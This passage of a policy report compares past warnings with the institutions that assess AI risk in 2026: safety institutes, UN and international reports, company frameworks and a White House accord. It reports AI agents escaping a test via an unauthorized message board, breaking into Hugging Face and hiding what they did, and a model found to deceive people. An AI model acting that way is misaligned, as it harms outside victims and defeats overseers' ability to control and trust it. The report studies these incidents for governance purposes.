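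This defeat left DuPont with less to lose from the next rule. American factories could now make more CFCs than they could sell, and the inflation-adjusted price stayed flat for over a decade. By 1986 the business was barely profitable. Substitutes would sell for five to ten times as much, and fewer companies could make them, but customers would not pay that price while CFCs were available. International limits would solve this problem for DuPont, which came out in favor of them that year. Its scientists had also just concluded that growing production would cause significant ozone loss, so the company had two reasons to support limits, and the record does not show which mattered more.

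Foresight can change both the costs and the benefits in the calculation that Sunstein describes. The first warning about CFCs made the second rule cheaper for the company that most needed to accept it. American officials knew what ozone damage might cost partly because EPA had estimated how many cancers it could cause.

A request could also fail when it asked little of people. Physicists would have given up little except credit by holding back a few papers on fission. Nearly every biologist would have lost nothing by leaving embryos unedited, but one man edited them anyway. In both cases, nobody could respond on behalf of everyone else. Overall, how much people had to give up largely determined how far a rule went and whom it exempted, and even a small request could fail without a client who could act for the whole group.

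### How far to trust the comparison

Seventeen episodes are too few to separate the effects of ten features, especially since the features often occur together. The ozone treaty had all ten. Most episodes with a substitute also had a precise line and organized support, so the counts cannot show which of these affected the outcome. The three ozone rows are also not independent, since the spray can ban helped shape what came after it.

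Eleven of the seventeen cases are American. American legislators can introduce bills without the government's support, and American agencies have unusual freedom to publish criticism of it, so warnings may have different effects in other countries. The cases are also famous, so the table probably misses warnings that officials quietly heeded. The European Environment Agency's volumes are also skewed, since they mostly collect warnings that people ignored. Clark and his coauthors chose their cases to develop ideas, and left others to test those ideas.

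The studies' agreement is also weaker confirmation than it seems, because they cover some of the same few events. Recombinant DNA is in the table, in Vermeer's study and in Aidinoff and Kaiser's essay, while encryption and the polygraph are each in the table and in one of the other two sources.

Hindsight affects the marks, because a client is easier to see in an institution that acted than in one that did not. Committees in Congress were responsible for consumer protection in 2000, so another reader might give the warning about online privacy a client. Websites could also have sold advertising without building profiles of their visitors, which would give the same warning a substitute. Among the seven less influential episodes, the number with a client would then rise from two to three, and the number with a substitute from none to one. The pattern would survive, but a few more changes like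 these would seriously weaken it. A better test would have two people mark every episode separately, using only documents written before each decision.

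## Institutions that try to foresee AI's risks

Most institutions that try to foresee the dangers of AI date from 2023 or later, so it is too early to judge their influence on outcomes. Their influence on decisions is easier to check. The table describes the main institutions as of December 2026. It includes their access to unreleased models because a company's newest systems can be well ahead of anything outsiders can examine. A decision counts as documented if a public record connects it to the institution's work.

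| Institution | Client | Lever | Time to an answer | Access to unreleased models | Who pays | Documented decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| International AI Safety Report | About 30 governments | None | About a year | No right to it | Mainly Britain, which supplies the staff | None found |
| United Nations scientific panel on AI | UN member states | None | A year for reports, about two months for a brief | No right to it | The UN supplies the staff | None found |
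| UK AI Security Institute | British ministers | None | Days to weeks | Yes, if companies agree | British taxpayers | OpenAI repaired safeguards in 2025 |
| US center for AI testing | Commerce Department and, informally, the White House | None of its own | Weeks | Yes, if companies agree | US taxpayers | OpenAI fixed two security flaws in 2025 |
| Independent forecasters and evaluators | Companies, governments and the public | None | Weeks to months | Sometimes, on the company's terms | Donors and some paying clients | Anthropic adopted a safety framework in 2023 |
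| Companies' own frameworks | The company's executives and board | The company's own rules, with some backing in law | Days to months | Full | The company | Anthropic added safeguards to a model in 2025 |

### Two international scientific reports

Britain launched the International AI Safety Report at a summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who helped invent modern AI, leads about 100 experts who review the research on what general-purpose AI can do, what harm it might cause and how well safeguards work. Full editions came out in January 2025 and February 2026. Like the big reviews of climate science, they set out evidence and don't recommend policies.

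The governments that nominated advisers to the International AI Safety Report have not promised to respond to it, and none appears to have credited it with prompting a law or regulation. It may have influenced how officials think, for example by giving those in different countries the same definitions, but that would be hard to detect.

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has a more formal position. The General Assembly created it in August 2025 and appointed its 40 members, who serve in a personal capacity, according to the panel's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026). The UN does not review or approve their findings. The panel's yearly reports must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", and they inform an intergovernmental meeting, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel is not allowed to cover military uses, much as the organizers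 at Asilomar in 1975 left out biological weapons.

The UN scientific panel released its preliminary report on July 1, 2026, days before the Global Dialogue held its first meeting, in Geneva. According to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), the panel warned that by the time policymakers have clear evidence, it may be too late to act. This is another instance of the Collingridge dilemma, which a yearly report does little to solve.

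The panel can also write shorter briefs, and an incident in July 2026 soon gave it reason to. *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), a letter from the chair of the House of Commons science committee, describes what happened. OpenAI was testing several AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own. The agents got past the limits of the test by communicating through an unauthorized message board, and they broke into Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models and data.

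The panel published a brief on the break-in on September 21, while world leaders were gathering in New York. Researchers had long warned that people could lose control of an AI system if the system had a bad goal, the ability to pursue it and surroundings that let it do so. The panel found that all three conditions had occurred together outside a laboratory. It did not predict a severe loss of control, but it did not treat its uncertainty as a sign of safety.

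The brief offered two lessons that call for different responses. The simpler one is that OpenAI neglected basic computer security, which ordinary rules could correct. The more worrying one is that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they did. No government has yet announced a decision because of the brief. Agreement between the UN panel and the International AI Safety Report would be weaker confirmation than it looks, because Bengio helps to lead both.

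### Government testers in Britain and the United States

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests companies' models for dangerous abilities, often before release. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities this way and says that ten other countries have set up similar bodies. The paper is an opinion piece, but OpenAI confirmed some of the practical effects in 2025, when it said it had changed its safeguards against biological misuse after AISI reported more than a dozen weaknesses.

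AISI has no legal power to make a company share a model. In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold new models back from the British testers because it wanted to make sure American systems were secure first (Deccan Chronicle, *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers*, 2026). This was the second time in a month that Anthropic had not submitted a model (Kelly, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, 2026). Access resumed after 17 days, when the administration reversed itself (The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models*, 2026). AISI's evidence therefore depends on the goodwill of foreign companies and of a foreign government.

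AISI's clearest influence on its own client came two months later. In a letter dated November 29, the AI Security Institute (2026) briefed Prime Minister Andy Burnham on the growing risks, and it published the letter the next day at his request. It said that current safety methods had "significant limitations" and that there was no reliable proof they would work for more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). The day the letter was published, Burnham called for an international agreement on AI and announced a Cabinet committee, which he will chair.

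The letter was probably one cause among several. Burnham had spoken to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind that weekend, and he believed AI had assisted a cyberattack on Britain's work and pensions ministry the week before. A government is also unlikely to have planned an international agreement overnight. Still, a prime minister publicly used the institute's findings to explain a decision, and this has not happened with either of the international reports.

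The American counterpart opened in the Commerce Department soon after AISI and has changed its name twice. It is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), a name that uses "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred term for AI. In 2025 it found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user, and OpenAI said it fixed them within one business day. The success was narrow, but government advisers rarely change a product that quickly.

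The American center has since weakened. It is tiny, has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026) reports that officials there, who are supposed to be independent, were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. Working closely with the White House could give the center a client that acts on its advice, but if the center no longer publishes, outsiders can't tell whether the client's wishes shaped its findings. The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) protected itself from this suspicion for years by publishing reports and having a board split evenly between the parties.

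Security agencies now do much of the American testing. Executive Order 14409, issued in June 2026, told them to build a classified test of how well AI models can hack. The government asks developers for access to any model above the test's threshold for up to 30 days before selected "trusted partners" receive it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. It proposes that federally funded research centers, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, check the work because they don't depend on developers for money, but acknowledges that this would add time and cost.

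Stanciuc (2026) reports in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* that the White House completed the voluntary testing framework in August, weeks after AI agents had broken into companies. The administration did not publish it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Although there are good reasons to keep a hacking test secret, the NSA's last attempt to win trust for a secret design, the Clipper chip, went badly, and its flaw came to light only because an outsider could experiment on the chip.

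It is also unclear how voluntary the American arrangements are. *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) reports that the administration asked OpenAI to restrict the release of GPT-5.6. It cites two people familiar with the matter who said officials were choosing who could use the newest systems, though a White House official denied giving approvals. If the report is right, the government changed an important commercial decision without a statute. Nothing public connects that decision to the center's research.

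### Independent evaluators and the companies' frameworks

Independent groups such as the Forecasting Research Institute and Epoch AI have no official client and publish forecasts and measurements for anyone to use. Their forecasters have recently tended to underestimate AI progress. No government or company decision appears to be based specifically on these forecasts.

Groups that test models have had more visible influence. METR argued early on that developers should say in advance which abilities would require stronger safeguards. Anthropic adopted such a policy in September 2023 and thanked METR for its help. In 2025 Apollo Research, another evaluator, tested an early version of Claude Opus 4 and advised Anthropic not to release it because it deceived people too readily. Anthropic trained the model further and released a later version. But Anthropic said its own tests had found similar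 problems, so it might have done the same without Apollo's advice.

Funding is a problem for these groups. METR is funded mainly by donations and doesn't take payment from developers for its evaluations, but it still needs them to give it access to their models. Some other evaluators sell services to the companies they examine. A developer that dislikes a result can choose a different tester next time.

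OpenAI and Google DeepMind have frameworks much like Anthropic's. They work roughly as follows:

1. The company names the abilities it considers dangerous, such as giving a novice real help in making a biological weapon.
2. It sets a threshold for each one.
3. It tests models during development and before release.
4. If a model reaches a threshold, the company applies stronger safeguards before releasing it.

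These frameworks have changed decisions. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with tighter security and stricter filters because it could not rule out that the model had crossed its threshold for help with weapons. Because Anthropic acted without proof of danger, this is one of the few examples in AI of foresight in the strict sense.

A company framework is weak because one organization writes the rule, runs the test, judges the result and can rewrite the rule. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to stop training more powerful models if its safeguards were not ready. It argued that pausing alone would help nobody if competitors carried on. The argument is reasonable, and physicists in 1939 could not agree to withhold their papers for the same reason. Promises that depend on what competitors do need someone with the power to hold all of them to the same rule.

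Some laws now support the frameworks. Since January 2026, California has required the largest developers to publish a framework and follow it. Each violation carries a fine of up to $1 million, a small sum for companies with billions of dollars in revenue. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess serious risks and report serious incidents. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine them up to 3% of worldwide sales. The act does not require developers to get approval before releasing a model.

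### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, six American companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House. The signers were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards among its contents. The accord had no dates. On December 3 the companies and the administration's AI task force agreed on some, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, sets out:

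| Deadline | What each company has promised |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a timetable for technical safety controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Try to have a committee of independent directors meet and check whether it is keeping these promises |

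The dates are an improvement on 1997, when the Clinton administration left online privacy to companies and promised to reconsider if that failed, but gave no date and put nobody in charge. This time anyone can check in January whether six companies have hired auditors, and a task force led by the director of national intelligence has a reason to ask. Published commitments may also carry some legal weight, because US regulators can sometimes punish a company for breaking a public promise.

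But the accord still lacks the most important promises. It sets no deadline for auditors to finish, and it remains voluntary, as Stan points out. The companies are to hire auditors a month before they have to set the minimum standards that the auditors would presumably check, and they will write those standards themselves. An auditor who finds a serious problem has no stated power to delay a release or tell the public.

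Auditors helped enforce the warning about the year 2000 computer problem in Britain because companies needed them to approve their accounts. The AI accord would have a similar means of enforcement if something valuable, such as a federal contract or insurance, depended on a clean audit. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026) reported in September that the White House was considering whether to make the accord binding, but the December dates did not make it binding.

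### The Manchester Compact

Britain wants to use its presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four aims:

- People can make AI do what they want, tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
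- The public can be confident that AI serves good purposes and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

AISI is due to publish proposed international standards before the G20 meets in Miami. The government will also offer AISI's expertise to other countries and to companies that want an independent evaluation. The government's latest budget added £500 million for testing advanced AI, cyber defenses, and protecting schools, hospitals and councils, but it does not specify how much of this will go to AISI.

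The G20 includes the United States and China, where the leading developers are, so it is a better place for such an agreement than a meeting of Britain's closest allies. However, G20 declarations are not binding, and the aims are too general to enforce because two inspectors could easily disagree about whether a developer had met them. The second and third aims could fairly easily become precise rules, such as a deadline for reporting incidents or a right of entry for named inspectors. The first may not be possible yet, given what AISI told the prime minister about existing methods.

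The Vienna Convention of 1985 set no limits on CFCs, but it authorized the talks that produced the Montreal Protocol two years later. An AI compact that set a date for negotiating binding rules could lead to a similar result. The order of events is less encouraging, because several countries had already restricted CFCs at home by 1985. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that Britain will seek an international agreement before it introduces its own AI law.

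Members of Parliament have been pressing for more than voluntary commitments. In September Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, asked the AI minister whether such commitments were still sufficient after the Hugging Face break-in. Britain has reason to hesitate, because a company that objected to a British law might release its models late there, or not at all. But the September interruption suggests that waiting is also risky, since a testing body without legal powers can lose its access at any time.

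### Which historical features carry over

The National Institutes of Health could write rules for recombinant DNA because it paid for most of the research. Private investors and customers now pay for most of the work on leading AI models, so no science agency could impose similar conditions on their developers. Governments are also customers and could set conditions on what they buy, but when the Clinton administration tried to set an encryption standard by buying in bulk, few others bought the product.

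Governments may be able to control AI more easily through hardware. Training a leading model takes many thousands of advanced chips, which only a few companies can make. Vermeer's study of earlier technologies found that governments control physical things much more easily than information, which favors rules about chips. Such rules would do little about a model that somebody has already trained, since a finished model is only a large file.

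Assessments have more trouble keeping up with AI than with most earlier technologies. An OTA report took about 24 months, and in less time than that AI systems went from failing nearly all of the FrontierMath problems to solving nearly all of them. A two-year study of what a particular model can do would be out of date by the time it was published. Two years would still be suitable for slower questions, such as who should pay when an AI agent causes damage. The existing bodies have adapted fairly well, with tests that take weeks and a UN brief that took about two months.

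Developers also hold much of the evidence about AI's risks. OTA's analysts could review published research on lie detectors, and anyone with the right instruments could measure ozone, but outsiders cannot test a model they do not have and may never learn of a failure inside a company. The Hugging Face break-in was harder to keep quiet because it had an outside victim. In her letter, Onwurah asked the minister what duty companies had to report such incidents and whether that duty was adequate.

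Few people understand the newest models, and they move between governments and developers. Onwurah objected that Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister, was staying on as chair of ARIA, a public research funding agency, while taking a senior role at Anthropic.

AI seems most similar to the ozone case in having a small number of leading firms. But some AI developers, many of them Chinese, release open-weight models, which anyone can download, alter and run without permission. CFC makers could not share their factories this way. The AI Security Institute found that two recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on hacking tasks as closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been 6 to 10 months.

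A rule that covered only the leading American firms would therefore control a given ability for perhaps half a year. That could still be useful if testers learn that a new model can find a certain kind of software flaw, because defenders would have some months to fix such flaws before the ability spreads. The delay would be much less useful against a danger that nobody can fix, such as easier ways of making a biological weapon.

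In nearly all the earlier cases where a warning had influence, a substitute was available for the practice it concerned. Some AI practices also have substitutes. A company can test its agents on a sealed network instead of one connected to the internet, or release a risky model to a few hundred security firms first. Building a more capable model has no obvious substitute, because customers pay for capability. People who warn about AI's risks should therefore have a better chance of influencing developers if they ask for a safer way of doing the same thing than if they ask them to stop.

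A precise line is also hard to find. The nearest equivalent to the 14-day limit in British embryo law is the amount of computation used in training, because it can be counted. The European act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations belongs in its most regulated class, and California's law starts at 10²⁶. But developers keep learning to get more ability from the same computation, so a fixed threshold becomes less meaningful every year. A line based on dangerous abilities would fit the risk better, but people would argue about every test for them. A computation threshold would need a procedure for regular revision, like the one in the ozone treaty.

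### Asilomar as a model for AI

In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of powerful technologies, held a conference on AI at Asilomar, where the biologists had met in 1975. The participants drew up principles, and the organizers kept the 23 that at least 90% of participants supported. One principle said that competing teams "should actively cooperate to avoid corner-cutting on safety standards". Another called for strict control of AI systems designed to improve or copy themselves. In 2018 California's legislature endorsed the principles in a nonbinding resolution.

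In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking developers to pause, for at least six months, the training of models more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. Thousands of people signed it, but no leading company paused.

The 1974 moratorium was much narrower, covering a few experiments at a few laboratories. The biologists could decide for themselves what to do next, and those who waited risked losing credit for a discovery. An AI researcher who signs a letter usually cannot stop an employer's project, and a company that waits may lose customers and investors. The biologists also had a funding agency that made their conclusions binding, while the 2017 principles were addressed to nobody in particular. Those principles do look farsighted, since they mentioned self-improving systems, the danger Burnham raised nine years later.

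Aidinoff and Kaiser's history of recombinant DNA gives another reason to think the 1975 Asilomar meeting is a poor model for AI. If self-policing was only a small part of the process, people who want to repeat the meeting are copying the wrong part. On this view, AI needs equivalents of what followed, such as the federal guidelines, the hearings in Cambridge, Massachusetts, and the years of revision. The historical evidence supports this view. Repeating Asilomar, even perfectly, would not give AI a body like the one that adopted the meeting's conclusions the next day.

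The biologists agreed in 1975 partly because they feared that courts and officials would otherwise impose harsher rules. The six companies may have signed the White House accord for a similar reason, since it came in the same year as the break-ins and widespread calls for a pause. If so, the accord's influence will depend on whether the threat of a law remains credible.

### An assessment office, licenses or waiting

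A standing assessment office would give a legislature its own experts on AI. Members now hear mainly from companies and from agencies that answer to the executive, the same situation that led Congress to create OTA. A permanent staff could answer small questions within days, as OTA's analysts did during the work on the Clean Air Act, and could publish what the American center no longer publishes. The office would cost very little compared with what companies spend on AI.

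The most serious objection is that governments seldom fail to act for lack of good advice. The least influential warnings in the comparison of past episodes were all accurate, including the Federal Trade Commission's warning to Congress about online privacy. An office that could only write reports would also know less than AISI, which sees some models before release. Supporters could partly meet this objection by giving the office a legal right to examine unreleased models and requiring a committee or minister to answer its warnings by a fixed date, though the committee or minister could still refuse to act.

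Licensing would directly address the problem of access. Under a system like the one Britain uses for embryo research, a developer would need permission to train or release a model above some threshold, and the regulator could refuse until it had the evidence it wanted. The rule would cover private companies regardless of who funded them. It would also protect careful companies from being undercut by less careful domestic competitors, a risk Anthropic gave as its reason for dropping its promise to pause.

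Licensing powerful models is difficult because nobody knows how to show that they are safe. If AISI is right that there is no reliable proof that current methods will work on stronger systems, a regulator that demanded proof would have to refuse every application, and one that did not would be officially approving models it could not show were safe. This is a stronger objection than the more common one, that licenses would protect large firms from smaller competitors.

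Advocates of licensing can reply that Parliament chose a limit inspectors could check and made clinics keep records, though it never settled when an embryo becomes a person. An AI license could likewise depend on things people already know how to verify, such as secure storage, tests on sealed networks and prompt reports of incidents. Such a license would reduce ordinary accidents like the break-in at Hugging Face, if the simpler explanation of that event is correct. It would do much less about a model that hides its goals, and would not reach open-weight models from countries that did not join.

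Waiting to regulate a technology, as the United States largely did with the internet, has advantages that critics underrate. Early rules and precautions are often misdirected. The Communications Decency Act targeted indecent posts, the rules on recombinant DNA guarded against a mostly imaginary danger, and much of the money spent on the year 2000 problem was probably wasted. Rules written for the AI of 2023, which mostly answered questions, would have suited the agents of 2026 poorly. Waiting also lets people discover uses that nobody would have thought to permit.

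However, companies and their customers adapt while a government waits, and the industry that develops has the money and motive to oppose rules later. This happened with personal data, and it may happen faster with AI because its developers are already among the richest companies in the world. The internet's harms were also mostly gradual, so lawmakers could still try to correct them after 25 years. An AI system that escaped human control might leave no such chance, although the UN panel avoided predicting this.

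A government that prefers to wait could reduce the danger by deciding beforehand what evidence would end the wait, such as a test result or a number of serious incidents in a year, and who would then have to act. The Clinton administration did not do this in its privacy policy. But the United States is no longer simply waiting. If the reports about GPT-5.6 are right, officials already influence who may use the newest models, under a test they have not published and without a law that a company could challenge in court.
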